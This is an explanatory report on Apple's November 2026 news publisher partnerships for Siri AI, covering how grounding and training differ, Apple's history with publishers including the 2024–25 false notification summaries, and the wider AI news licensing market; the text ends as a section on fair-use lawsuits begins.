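# Apple's November 2026 partnerships with news publishers for Siri AI

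## What Apple announced, and how an assistant answers a news question

Siri AI is Apple's rebuilt version of Siri, the assistant it has shipped on its phones since 2011. The older Siri mainly carried out commands, such as setting a timer or calling a contact. Siri AI also composes answers to open questions. On Monday 30 November 2026 Apple announced commercial partnerships with news publishers whose reporting Siri AI will use in those answers. The company named 21 organisations, among them the Associated Press, the BBC, CNN and The Washington Post, and ended the list with "and many more, with additional publishers to come".

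The partner publishers supply "past and real-time reporting", meaning both archived and newly published stories. Apple will integrate this reporting into what it calls "broad world knowledge responses". The term "broad world knowledge" dates from the launch release of 8 June, where Apple (2026) used it for the assistant's ability to get current information from the web and generate an answer from it. The examples in June were the time and place of the next solar eclipse and the date of a musician's visit to town. Both have one checkable answer that rarely changes. News questions are harder because the right answer can change within hours and outlets may disagree about it.

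Apple also committed to including source links when Siri AI answers a request for information. Users can tap a link to read further on the publisher's platform. As Siri AI reaches more countries, Apple plans to sign more global and regional publishers so that answers can draw on local news.

### Who can use it, and where

Siri AI was still in beta on the day of the announcement. It works in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on devices running version 27.2 or later of Apple's operating systems, and it is not available to children under 13. In June, Apple planned to start with only English. Further languages arrived on 26 October, according to Apple's newsroom, six weeks after the company's main autumn software release.

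According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, iOS 27 runs on phones as old as the iPhone 11, but Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 16 or a newer model. Owners also have to choose "Try Siri AI (Beta)" in the settings, and can later switch back to the old assistant, now called Siri Classic.

Siri AI is not available on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch in the European Union. In the November notes, Apple says only that it is working with the EU on "a path forward". Under the terms Apple gave in June, people in the EU can use Siri AI on a Mac or a Vision Pro headset. So although French is one of the six languages, a reader in Paris cannot ask Siri AI about the news on an iPhone. In June Apple also ruled out China while it worked through regulatory requirements there. Apple does not mention China in the November notes.

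Siri AI depends partly on models that run on servers, and Apple limits how much each person can use such features in a day. The limit can vary with the complexity of the request and the load on the system. Apple gives no number, so it is unclear how many news questions a free user can ask in a day. According to Apple's support article, someone who reaches the limit has to wait for the feature to become available again. Apple's usage terms also allow it to change the limits at any time. Apple will charge for expanded access at some later date, and 9to5Mac reported that most plans of iCloud+, Apple's paid storage subscription, would include some of it.

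### What Apple left out

The release contains no financial figures. Inquisitr's *Apple brings CNN, BBC and AP journalism into Siri AI* (2026) noted the same day that Apple had not disclosed the financial terms. Public information about those terms comes from press reports.

Apple also did not say when each publisher's stories would start to appear. It said the reporting "will be integrated", for publishers ranging from a South Korean daily to a New Zealand broadcaster. Siri AI could already draw on open web pages before the partnerships, so a BBC link in an answer on 1 December does not show that the BBC's contract had taken effect.

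The stated purpose of the partnerships is accuracy, and here too the release has no numbers. Apple writes that they will make responses "even more timely and accurate", but gives no baseline. The nearest thing to evidence is a technical overview from the summer, in which Apple described the models behind its new software and how in-house graders had compared them with the previous generation. On general text prompts, the graders preferred the main server model's answers 64.7 percent of the time and its 2025 predecessor's 8.7 percent of the time. They also scored truthfulness as one of several qualities, but Apple published no separate result for it and none for news. A model that does much better than its predecessor in this comparison could still make many errors about current events.

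John Voorhees, who reviewed the Mac version over the summer, recalled noticeable gaps in the assistant's coverage of current events. In *Siri AI Is Getting Better at the News*, he wrote that he expected the new partners to help fill them. This is one reviewer's impression of pre-release software, so it helps explain the reason for the deals more than it measures their effect.

The last omission concerns training, and it takes some explaining.

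### Training and grounding

An AI company can use a news article in two quite different ways.

Training happens before anyone asks a question. A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters (the smallest of Apple's current models has 3 billion), which software uses to compute which words are likely to come next. During training, engineers run text through the model, and a procedure adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model predicts that text better. An article used this way faintly influences everything the model later generates, but the model stores no labelled copy of it, so there is no dependable way to trace a sentence back to the article and link to it. Anything published after the company closed its training data is absent from the model.

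Grounding happens after the question arrives. The system fetches documents and places extracts from them next to the question, and the model generates an answer from the combined text without any change to its parameters. Engineers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation, and PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, applied that term to Siri AI in June. Grounding leaves a publisher with more control, because an article that the system can no longer fetch drops out of later answers. It also makes it possible to count each use of an article.

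The wording of Apple's release fits grounding much better than training. No company retrains a model every few minutes, so the system has to get "real-time" reporting some other way. Apple places the reporting in "responses", whereas a company announcing a training licence would probably write about models. Apple also promises links to sources "referenced to generate the answer", which requires the system to have particular documents available as it writes. On the day of the announcement, the German technology writer Alex Olma, in *Apple partners with news organisations to expand access to news content* (2026), also took the language to suggest retrieval of information, and found nothing in it about sharing revenue or training models.

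Still, silence about training does not rule it out. One contract can permit both uses, and MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content to Power* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that earlier Apple deals had included training rights. Apple's technical overview lists data "licensed or purchased from third parties" among the material for its current models, as does Apple's (2026) summary of training datasets, dated 1 January. It remains unclear whether any of the 21 publishers has granted such rights for Siri AI.

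Apple does separate the two uses for websites that have no contract with it. Its crawler, Applebot, collects pages for Apple's search features, and in *About Applebot*, a support page that it revised on the day of the June launch, Apple gives site owners a different control for each purpose:

| A site owner wants to | Control | What happens to the site in Apple's search |
|---|---|---|
| keep pages out of model training | a rule against "Applebot-Extended" in the site's instructions to crawlers | pages can still appear as before |
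| keep a page out of generated answers | a "nosnippet" tag on the page | the page can appear, but by title only |
| keep Applebot away altogether | a rule against "Applebot" itself | Applebot does not collect the pages |

A publisher loses less by refusing to let Apple use its content for training than by refusing to let Apple use it in answers. In September Apple added a sentence to the page saying that refusing training does not affect search ranking, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Site Rules For Applebot-Extended Are Not Considered In Ranking For Search* (2026) reported. A publisher that refuses use in answers loses the short description that might persuade someone to click.

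Under these rules, Apple could already ground answers in open pages without paying, so paywalls are probably part of the reason for the commercial partnerships. If a publisher marks a page as subscriber-only, Apple will list it in search results but will not use its text for generated answers. Apple also says, in a separate notice on model training and privacy, that Applebot does not crawl sites behind a paywall or a login. Several of the new partners sell subscriptions, and a contract could give Siri AI access to their subscriber-only stories and archives. It could also secure permission from publishers that had used the controls above to keep Apple out. This is an inference from the rules. Apple has not described how the partners' text reaches its systems, or whether it includes subscriber-only stories.

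### One question, step by step

Apple has not fully explained how Siri AI turns a news question into a linked answer. Its support and privacy pages confirm parts of the process, and the way other assistants commonly work suggests the rest. MacRumors' *LLM Siri With 'World Knowledge' Search Feature Coming in Early 2026* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that Apple was building an "answer engine" to summarise search results. A digest of that coverage on thenote.app, under the same title, listed three components: a planner, a search system and a summariser. Apple never confirmed that design, though it is close to the standard one.

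In an invented example, transit workers in Toronto walk out on a Monday. Late on Wednesday the union and the transit agency reach a tentative agreement, which the members still have to approve, and the agency plans to restart service on Friday. On Thursday morning a commuter asks Siri AI, "Is the transit strike over?" A good answer would be that there is a tentative deal, but trains are not yet running and the members still have to vote.

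#### Deciding to search

The system first has to decide whether the question needs a search. If it skips the search, the model answers from its parameters alone. Its training data closed before this strike began, so it could produce a fluent sentence about an earlier Toronto strike. Apple's *Search & Privacy* notice, dated 26 October 2026, confirms that Siri makes such a decision, stating that when Siri "needs to go out to the web", the request "or a subset of it" may go to Apple. Apple has not published how Siri decides when a search is needed.

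The word "subset" points to a second risk. Assistants commonly rewrite a spoken question as a shorter search query, and Siri AI may well do the same. If a commuter's question is shortened to "transit strike", the query no longer specifies this morning or the city, though the system could add the city back from the user's approximate location.

#### Finding pages

Next the system looks for documents. Apple confirms that material from Applebot can supply up-to-date content for Siri's world-knowledge answers. It also lists five factors, with no fixed weights, that its search may use to rank results: how much people engage with a result, how well the page matches the search terms, the number and quality of links from other sites, the user's approximate location, and the page's design.

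That list omits two things, the first of which is the age of a page. Recency probably still counts, since Apple does not present the list as complete and a news search that ignored dates would be close to useless. But the listed factors favour pages that have had time to gather clicks and links, so a widely read article from Monday with the walkout in its headline could outrank a short report from Thursday morning. Apple also stores copies of crawled pages to avoid fetching them again. A stored copy may predate a correction, and how often Apple refreshes its copies of news pages is not public.

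Apple also has not stated whether a partner's story ranks above an equally relevant story from a publisher without a contract. For the Toronto question, the partners include the Toronto Star and The Globe and Mail, but the best source might be the transit agency's service page or a small local site. Voorhees, who publishes a small site, objected that Apple offers deals like these only to the largest publications.

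The partnerships should help most at this step, because they let Siri AI use stories that were previously unavailable to it because of a paywall or a publisher's refusal. The added sources should narrow the gaps Voorhees found over the summer if missing sources caused them, but the deals alone will not narrow them if the cause was a failure to search or poor ranking.

#### Selecting passages

A search may return dozens of long pages, more than a model can usefully process at once. Assistants generally split the pages into passages, score each passage against the question and give the model the best few. Apple calls what it takes from crawled pages "additional context", which fits this practice, but it has not said how Siri AI divides pages, how many passages it keeps, or whether it selects passages in a separate step.

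Splitting a news story into passages is risky because journalists spread qualifications throughout the story. The opening paragraph of the Thursday report might announce a deal to end the strike, with the vote in paragraph six and the Friday restart in a box at the side. A system that keeps only the opening can give a false answer based on an accurate passage. Live blogs are riskier because one page can contain both "talks have collapsed" and "agreement reached", and a passage can easily lose its time stamp.

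#### Writing the answer

The model then uses the question and passages to write an answer. Siri AI is confirmed to generate its answers. Apple's technical overview also mentions work on the main server model's ability to accurately recall information in its context window, the text a model can take in at one time. Grounding requires this ability. Apple does not specify which of its models writes replies about the news.

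Even with ideal passages, the output can be wrong. The model may drop the word "tentative", attribute the union's demand to the agency, or combine two reports from different days into a sequence of events that never happened. It may also fill a gap with something it learned in training, such as the terms of an older settlement. Apple has had similar trouble before. TechRepublic's *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for Siri AI Content* recalled the AI-generated news summaries that Apple tried out in late 2024, which contained errors even though the software was condensing publishers' own text. Permission to use good reporting gives the model better material, but it doesn't affect how accurately the model conveys it.

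#### Attaching the links

The last step is adding source links. Apple's commitment to these became firmer over the year. The June version of *About Applebot* said an answer "may include" links, but by November the wording was that responses "include" them. Apple has not disclosed how the links are generated. Some assistants have the model insert a marker after each claim as it writes, and others match the finished sentences to source passages. The crudest method is to list every page the search returned.

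How well a link supports an answer depends on how the link was chosen. A list of everything fetched can include a page that contributed nothing to the answer, and matching sentences to pages afterwards can pair a sentence with a page that only covers the same topic. In the Toronto case, "the strike is over" might carry a link to an article whose sixth paragraph contradicts it, and the link would still make the answer look better supported. Syndication can also send readers to a site that did none of the reporting. If the Associated Press writes a story and forty newspapers run it under licence, the link can go to any of the forty.

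Links also need a screen. Siri AI works through AirPods and in cars, and Siri answers aloud when someone activates it by voice. Apple's release doesn't explain how someone who only hears an answer would learn where it came from.

Publishers may learn how often Siri AI draws on their sites, because Apple's October privacy notice allows it to share aggregated data with them about the websites behind its search responses. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* says the company may also store the links that people open from world-knowledge searches, if they have opted in. Apple has not announced whether it will share data about those links with publishers.

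## Apple and news publishers before Siri AI, 2015 to 2025

### Apple News and Apple News+

In June 2015, Apple announced Apple News, a free app that collects stories from many publishers and selects them by a reader's interests (Apple, 2015). Stories can open inside the app, in a layout format Apple designed, so people can read a newspaper there without visiting its website. In April 2020, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, put the app's audience at 125 million people a month, according to *New York Times ditches Apple News because of low returns for publisher* (Turvill, 2020).

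Publishers earn money from the free app through advertising. According to Apple's guide for publishers, *Generate revenue*, a publisher keeps all the money from ads it sells itself and 70 percent of the money from ads Apple sells inside the publisher's articles. Apple also sells ads that run between articles and shares half of that income among participating publishers, in proportion to the time readers spend in each one's articles.

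Some publishers have earned very little from large audiences on Apple News. In Digiday's *Apple News ad monetization still ‘abysmal’ for some*, from spring 2025, an unnamed executive at a large news publisher said the app brought in ad revenue in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and thought the same traffic on the publisher's own site would earn millions. Apple bars programmatic advertising, the automated auctions through which many sites sell ad space, and restricts ad targeting to protect users' privacy. The Guardian's US edition did better, earning a seven-figure sum from Apple News, just under a tenth of its revenue, though its deputy editor, Jane Spencer, still considered that low for the traffic.

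Apple News+, the paid version, followed in March 2019. It cost $9.99 a month and offered more than 200 magazines and some paywalled newspaper stories. The division of that fee is known only from press reports. Digiday's *‘Bundles always dilute the brand’*, citing several publishing sources, reported that Apple would keep 50 percent and divide the rest among publishers by how much time readers spent with each publisher's content. The Wall Street Journal had described the same split a month earlier, according to MacRumors' *Magazine Publishers Support Apple's 50% Split for Paid Apple News Service* (2019). Apple did not respond to Digiday's request for comment.

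News+ is an early usage-based pool, in which publishers divide a sum according to their share of total use. If a million people subscribe at $9.99 a month, publishers share about $5 million a month, and a magazine with 2 percent of all reading time receives about $100,000. If every subscriber reads twice as much of everything, the magazine still gets $100,000, because its share is the same. If subscribers read the magazine as much as before but spend longer with other titles, its payment falls. Reporters later described a pool for Siri AI as well.

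Publishers complained to Digiday that reading time was a poor measure of value. It doesn't reflect what a story cost to produce, so an investigation that took months earns no more than an essay read for the same amount of time. It also favours long text over photography. Some expected publishers to change what they offered to increase reading time.

Many magazines had little choice about joining, because long contracts already committed them to Texture, a magazine subscription service that Apple had bought in 2018. Nieman Lab (2019), a Harvard publication about journalism, relayed a report that Apple had paid $100 million up front for Texture and guaranteed four magazine groups, Condé Nast, Hearst, Meredith and Rogers, $385 million in revenue over three years. Apple would have needed more than 1.3 million subscribers just to cover those sums, or roughly 1.6 percent of Apple News users, who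 numbered around 85 million by one publisher's count. A consultant told Digiday that news publishers typically convert less than 1 percent of their audience into paying subscribers.

Multiple sources told Digiday that Apple was not offering revenue guarantees, so other publishers apparently carried the risk of a slow start themselves. Nine months after the launch, MacRumors (2019) summarised a further Digiday report that most publishers were underwhelmed and that the service had little impact on their bottom lines.

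### Why some publishers stayed out or left

The New York Times and The Washington Post both declined to join News+, partly because Apple would keep half of the revenue, control the relationship with the customer and hold most of the data about who read what. Mark Thompson, then chief executive of the Times, also argued that selling news in a bundle for far less than a newspaper subscription set a dangerous precedent.

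Jeff Bezos, the owner of the Washington Post, objected to joining News+ because the paper would not know the names of people who read it there or how to contact them, so they would be Apple's subscribers. *As clicks dry up for news sites* (Tani, 2024), a report for the news site Semafor, draws this account from a book by Marty Baron, the Post's former editor. The Post did stay in Apple's free app.

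A newspaper with a strong subscription business risks losing a full-price subscriber each time someone chooses the bundle. This risk is much smaller for publishers with few subscribers. "Why not take a chance?" a source at one participating publisher told Digiday.

In June 2020 the Times left the free app too. Daring Fireball's *The New York Times Pulls Out of Apple News* (2020) quoted the paper's own report on the decision, in which it complained that Apple News gave it few direct ties to its readers and little say in how the business ran. TheWrap's *New York Times Ends Partnership With Apple News* reproduced a staff memo in which Meredith Kopit Levien, then the paper's chief operating officer, said that any platform the Times worked with had to offer "a direct path for sending those readers back into our environments", and that Apple News did not.

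Axios' *The New York Times bails on Apple News* (2020) reported that the newspaper's departure from Apple News made people in the industry wonder whether other publishers that relied on subscriptions would follow. No general exit followed, and a year later Apple also gave publishers a financial reason to stay. Its News Partner Program let publishers that took part in Apple News pay Apple 15 percent instead of 30 percent on subscriptions sold on an iPhone, according to Nieman Lab's *Apple now wants to be your “News Partner”* (2021).

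### Growing dependence

News+ became more important to publishers as Facebook turned away from news and traffic from Google became erratic. Tani found that The Daily Beast, which joined News+ in late 2023, was on track to earn $3 million to $4 million from Apple in 2024, more than its own subscription programme brought in. Time told Semafor that it earned a seven-figure sum from Apple News each year. The publishers supplied these figures, and Apple declined to tell Tani how many people subscribe to News+.

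Some publishers had also begun to produce stories for Apple. Dotdash Meredith, a large magazine company, had teams making content exclusively for News+, and Apple commissioned pieces for holidays and anniversaries. Tani thought publishers were unlikely to find a better partner than Apple among the big technology companies, but warned that Apple could lose interest in news as Facebook had. He also expected News+ to take some subscribers from the publishers that supplied it.

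By March 2025 News+ had over 400 titles and cost $12.99 a month, according to Digiday's *Publishers see Apple News+ as a stable revenue stream*. The Atlantic's chief growth officer, Megha Garibaldi, called Apple "by far the most valuable syndication partner" the magazine had. Apple depended on publishers in turn, because News+ sells access to their paywalled stories. When Apple later sought material for Siri AI, it was already paying hundreds of titles every month, and most seem to have been content with the arrangement.

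### Offers for training rights

Late in 2023 Apple sought publishers' permission to use their archives in developing generative AI, according to a New York Times story that Deccan Herald republished. Four people familiar with the discussions said Apple had floated multiyear deals worth at least $50 million. It had approached Condé Nast, NBC News and IAC, the parent company of The Daily Beast and Dotdash Meredith. The Times did not specify how many years the money would cover, or whether the $50 million was for one deal or several. Apple declined to comment.

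Some of the publishers were lukewarm. Several executives considered the terms too expansive, according to three people familiar with the negotiations. Apple's first proposal covered archives broadly and could have left publishers legally liable for Apple's use of their stories. Apple was also vague about how it meant to apply generative AI to news, which worried publishers because Apple already had a large news audience and could become a competitor.

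Other executives saw a possible partnership. Apple was asking permission before using their articles, while publishers accused some rivals of training on articles first and offering to pay only afterward. OpenAI had already made an agreement with the German publisher Axel Springer.

The outcome of the talks is only partly public. Apple trains its models on licensed data that could include news archives, and the Wall Street Journal reported that earlier Apple deals included training rights, which suggests that some publishers signed. It is unclear whether Condé Nast, NBC News or IAC accepted the offer, or at what price.

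### Applebot-Extended

Apple did not need to negotiate to train on open websites, because it may use the pages that Applebot already collects for search unless a site objects. Sites can object through Applebot-Extended, a control that Apple introduced in June 2024. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Updates Applebot Docs With Applebot-Extended, Reverse DNS & More* reproduced the wording. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Updates Applebot Docs* (2025) quoted Apple's sentence about training on Applebot data more than a year before PPC Land described it as new in June 2026.

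Applebot-Extended is a label used in robots.txt, the public text file of a site's instructions for crawlers. It affects only what Apple may do with pages that Applebot has collected. Despite its name, it is not a second crawler.

A publisher that wants to refuse AI training but stay in Apple's search results adds two lines to its robots.txt file. The first names Applebot-Extended, and the second gives the part of the site to exclude from training, with a single slash meaning the whole site. Apple's own example excludes only a folder called "private", so a newspaper that copied it unchanged would leave the rest of its site open to training.

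A site that does nothing has in effect agreed to let Apple train AI models on its content. When a site has instructions for Google's crawler but none for Applebot, Apple follows the Google ones, but PPC Land notes that Applebot-Extended needs its own rule. Opting out also doesn't affect models that Apple has already trained.

*Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, by the digital PR company BuzzStream, covered the 50 biggest news sites in the UK and the 50 biggest in the US, and found that 61 percent of them blocked Applebot-Extended. By comparison, 62 percent blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 46 percent blocked Google's equivalent of Applebot-Extended. Press Gazette reported in January 2026 that the BBC and The New York Times were among the publishers that blocked every AI crawler in the study.

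The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, found a lower rate across a broader set of sites. Its *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that 29.5 percent of the sites the IPTC crawls block Applebot-Extended. BuzzStream looked only at the largest sites, which may explain much of the difference.

These figures show how many publishers refuse to let Apple train on their work for free. They are weak evidence of how many would refuse a paid license, since a publisher that hopes to license its archive has good reason to block free use first. The BBC was blocking AI crawlers in the same year that it planned to open talks with AI companies, and it became one of Apple's partner publishers in November 2026.

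### False alerts under publishers' names

The worst dispute of these years was over a feature that Apple had not asked publishers' permission for. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of generative AI features, began to reach UK users on 11 December 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature*. One of these features summarises the notifications that apps send to a phone's lock screen.

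When a phone's owner misses several alerts from a news app, the phone groups them and a language model rewrites the group as one short text, with a few words for each story, separated by semicolons. The text appears under the news app's name and logo. Apart from a small icon marking it as a summary, it looks like the publisher's own alert.

The model was condensing headlines that were already short, and in several cases it changed what they meant:

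| Shown as coming from | False summary | What the outlet had reported |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, 21 November 2024 | "Netanyahu arrested" | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest |
| BBC News, December 2024 | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | Mangione, the suspect in the killing of a US health insurance executive, had an angry outburst outside court |
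| BBC News, 3 January 2025 | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" | Littler had won the semi-final of the darts tournament |
| BBC Sport, 3 January 2025 | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | Apparently a story about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player |

The BBC could not independently verify the New York Times example, which a ProPublica journalist had posted as a screenshot. The BBC's own cases are better documented because it could compare the summary with the alert it had sent. The alert about Mangione began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court". The summary kept his name and mentioned a shooting, but presented him as the victim.

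The tennis error is odder because Nadal is Spanish. The model seems to have kept the nationality from the real story and attached a much more famous name. The same summary correctly showed that Littler had yet to play Michael van Gerwen in the final, according to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. Some users of the BBC Sport app received that summary on the same day that an Apple alert stated to some users of the BBC News app that Littler was already champion.

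How often such errors happened is unknown. The known cases became public because someone noticed them and took a screenshot, and Apple did not disclose how many reports it had received from users. In the BBC's examples, the other stories in the same summary were mostly accurate. Summaries differed from phone to phone, depending on which alerts had arrived and which the owner had missed. The BBC therefore could not see everything that had gone out under its name or send a correction to the people who had read a false version.

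#### The complaints and Apple's reply

The BBC complained to Apple within days of the UK launch and asked it to fix the problem. Apple declined to comment publicly. The following week, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to remove the feature, as Reilly reported for CNN in *Apple urged to remove new AI feature after falsely summarizing news reports*.

Apple first responded formally on 6 January 2025, after the errors about Littler and Nadal. It said that the features were in beta and the summaries were optional, and it encouraged users to report any that looked wrong. It also promised a software update within weeks to "further clarify" when Apple Intelligence had summarized a text. The BBC replied that the summaries in some cases "completely contradict" its reporting.

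Apple planned to label the summaries more clearly, but critics said labels would not make them more accurate. Vincent Berthier of Reporters Without Borders said the plan "just transfers the responsibility to users", who would have to check each alert. The UK's National Union of Journalists also wanted the feature removed. The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* quoted an interview in which Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of The Guardian, called the technology "out of control".

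#### Suspension and return

Later in January, after another faulty summary, this time of Washington Post content, Apple turned off summaries for all news and entertainment apps in the test version of iOS 18.3 and the matching iPad and Mac software, describing them as "temporarily unavailable". It kept summaries for other apps but put them in italics. An analysis in the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called this a rare U-turn. The BBC welcomed the pause, while Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature kept off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines.

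Apple brought the news summaries back about six months later, on 22 July 2025, in the fourth test version of iOS 26. Users now had to choose whether to switch them on for news and entertainment apps. Those who did saw a warning in red, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." They could also report a bad summary directly. AppleInsider noted that news and entertainment was the only category with a warning.

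Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* quoted Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica, who considered the red disclaimer the main change. Apple may have improved the model during those six months, but the visible changes were to consent and labelling. They did not meet the demand for zero risk, and Apple warned users that a summary might be wrong.

#### Why the name on an error matters

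A false summary under a publisher's name harms the publisher because readers have every reason to think the publisher wrote it. Someone who installs the BBC News app has chosen to get alerts from the BBC, so if an alert with the BBC's logo falsely reports that a murder suspect has shot himself, they would naturally blame the BBC for the error. A news organisation depends on its readers' trust, and the BBC could lose that trust without having made a mistake. Readers were also unlikely to check the summary, since the feature was meant to spare them from opening every alert.

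When an answer with source links contains an error, more of the blame should fall on Apple. The user asked Siri AI a question and knows that Siri AI is replying. The publisher appears as a source, often beside others, and a user who doubts the answer can open the article and compare the two.

That protection depends on how Siri AI puts the answer together. If it attributes a false claim to the BBC by name, the reader is in much the same position as with the alerts. In 2024, the BBC could also object that Apple had attributed claims to it that it hadn't made, without asking. Partner publishers lose that argument because they have agreed to have their reporting used in Siri AI's answers.

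## How AI companies came to pay for news, 2023 to 2026

When Apple announced its partnerships in November 2026, other AI companies had been paying news publishers for more than three years. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed the first such agreement, with the Associated Press (AP), in July 2023. Microsoft, Perplexity, Amazon, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral followed. Anthropic, which had long held that it didn't need licences, reportedly signed its first in November 2026 as well. Thesis9's *Why Is Apple Paying News Publishers for Siri AI?* (2026) describes Apple as late to this market. By then publishers had a fair idea of what to charge, and the form of payment had changed.

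### Flat fees for archives

The AP licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI, partly in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology. Axel Springer signed with OpenAI in December 2023. Its contract went further than the AP's by letting ChatGPT summarise and link to current stories, including some behind a paywall. Le Monde in France and Prisa Media in Spain followed. In spring 2024, the Financial Times became the fifth news organisation to sign, by the Columbia Journalism Review's count.

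Most publishers could expect modest sums. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering between $1 million and $5 million a year for training rights, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026). That May, News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and The Times of London, signed a deal with OpenAI reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, ten times the top of that range. The Journal reported that the total included credits for using OpenAI's technology, so the cash portion was smaller.

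These early deals mainly paid flat fees, which gave publishers predictable income but did not rise with the number of answers that used their stories. A publisher that sells training rights also can't withdraw its archive from a model that OpenAI has already trained, so OpenAI has less reason to pay for the same articles again when the contract ends. An assistant that answers questions about the news, however, needs new reporting every day.

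### Payment for current reporting

Current reporting became more valuable to AI companies as their chatbots began to search the web. In October 2024 Reuters agreed to let Meta's chatbot use its stories to answer news questions in real time, in return for payments over several years, according to Digiday. Axios signed a three-year agreement with OpenAI in January 2025 that covers the use of its stories in answers, with attribution and links. *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* reports that OpenAI also gave Axios money to open four local newsrooms. Mistral licensed stories from Agence France-Presse.

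The New York Times licensed its work to Amazon in May 2025, while it was suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Amazon can train its models on Times stories and show summaries and short excerpts of them, such as on its voice assistant Alexa. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year. In 2026 Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express in Britain, made a deal covering Alexa and Amazon's Nova model, under which Amazon pays according to use. Alexa is the product most like Siri, so these two contracts are probably the closest precedents for Apple's.

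In December 2025 Google announced its first AI deals with news publishers, including The Guardian, The Washington Post and the Financial Times. It avoided the word "licensing", possibly because buying a licence can look like an admission that it needed one. Instead, it described the deals as building on its existing partnerships with publishers, most of which fall under its Google News Showcase scheme. By October 2026 CNN and Reach had joined.

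Meta signed CNN, Fox News and People Inc., the magazine company formerly called Dotdash Meredith. In 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $50 million a year to use News Corp's content in its AI products. Together with the OpenAI contract, that could bring News Corp roughly $100 million a year. A publisher can evidently sell the same reporting to several AI companies, as the AP has done with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Apple.

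Anthropic held out longest against paying for news. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, described the company as having bet on its legal right to use such material while rivals paid. In early November 2026 Adweek, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Anthropic had made a deal with the AP. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, would show the AP's results live on the night of the US midterm elections and credit the AP for them, according to IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Adweek's story. The two companies did not disclose the agreement's price or length. The purchase is narrow, and because copyright does not protect facts such as vote counts, Anthropic was probably paying more for fast and reliable delivery than for legal permission.

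### Payment by use

Perplexity, whose product searches the web and writes answers with links, began by sharing revenue with publishers. In October 2025 it set aside $42.5 million for publishers as part of Comet Plus, a subscription tied to its web browser, Comet. According to CJR, a publisher's content counts as used when a person reads it in Comet, when it appears in an AI search result there, or when Comet's AI agent uses it to complete a task. A publisher can therefore earn money from an article that no person opened, which is impossible under Apple News+ because it pays by reading time.

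Microsoft has set up a Publisher Content Marketplace, with the AP, USA Today Co. and People Inc. as launch partners. Neil Vogel, People Inc.'s chief executive, said Microsoft pays his company for each use, and compared the company's earlier deal with OpenAI to an all-you-can-eat meal. A publisher's income from per-use fees does not depend on how popular its competitors are, as it does with a shared pool like that of News+.

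The scheme with the most public detail comes from ProRata, a much smaller company. Marina Adami described it in an article for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. ProRata makes a question box that publishers place on their article pages. When a reader types in a question, the system writes an answer from the article on that page and from work that other publishers have licensed to ProRata. An advertisement chosen to fit the conversation appears with the answer. ProRata calculates how much of the answer came from each publisher and pays them half of the advertising revenue in those proportions.

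If the ads beside a batch of answers earn $1,000, ProRata keeps $500. If its software attributes 60 percent of the text to a national newspaper, 30 percent to a news agency and 10 percent to a local site, the three receive $300, $150 and $50. They get this money even if the question box was on someone else's website, and that site can earn something too. Unlike Perplexity's pool, the total has no upper limit, but it also has no guaranteed minimum.

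When Adami wrote, ProRata had agreements with more than 200 content partners, covering almost 1,500 publications. Its box was running on just over 150 of them, so half of the advertising revenue may not yet amount to much. The split also depends on ProRata's own software. If two outlets reported the same fact, the software determines which to credit, and an outlet has no obvious way to check the result. Any system of payment by use has this problem, because usually only the AI company knows what its system used.

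The ten arrangements below show how the market changed. Six of them have no public price.

| Parties | Date | Training or grounding | Form of payment | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP and OpenAI | July 2023 | Training, on part of the archive | Undisclosed, with access to technology | Not public |
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | Both | Mainly a flat fee, partly in credits | More than $250 million over five years, according to Press Gazette |
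| Reuters and Meta | October 2024 | Grounding | Payment over several years | Not public |
| Axios and OpenAI | January 2025 | Grounding | Includes funding for four newsrooms | Not public |
| The New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | Both | Annual payment | $20 million to $25 million a year, according to The Wall Street Journal |
| Perplexity and Comet Plus publishers | October 2025 | Grounding | Usage-based pool | $42.5 million for all publishers, according to CJR |
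| Google and The Guardian, The Washington Post, the Financial Times and others | December 2025 | Unclear | Extension of existing partnerships | Not public |
| Reach and Amazon | 2026 | Grounding for Alexa; unclear for the Nova model | Based on use | Not public |
| News Corp and Meta | 2026 | Unclear | Annual payment | Up to $50 million a year, according to Press Gazette |
| AP and Anthropic | November 2026 | Grounding, for election results | Undisclosed | Not public |

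### The lawsuits over training

AI companies also buy licences because they might lose in court. The US doctrine of fair use allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the new use, especially whether it is "transformative"; the nature of the original; how much of it was copied; and the effect on the market for the original.

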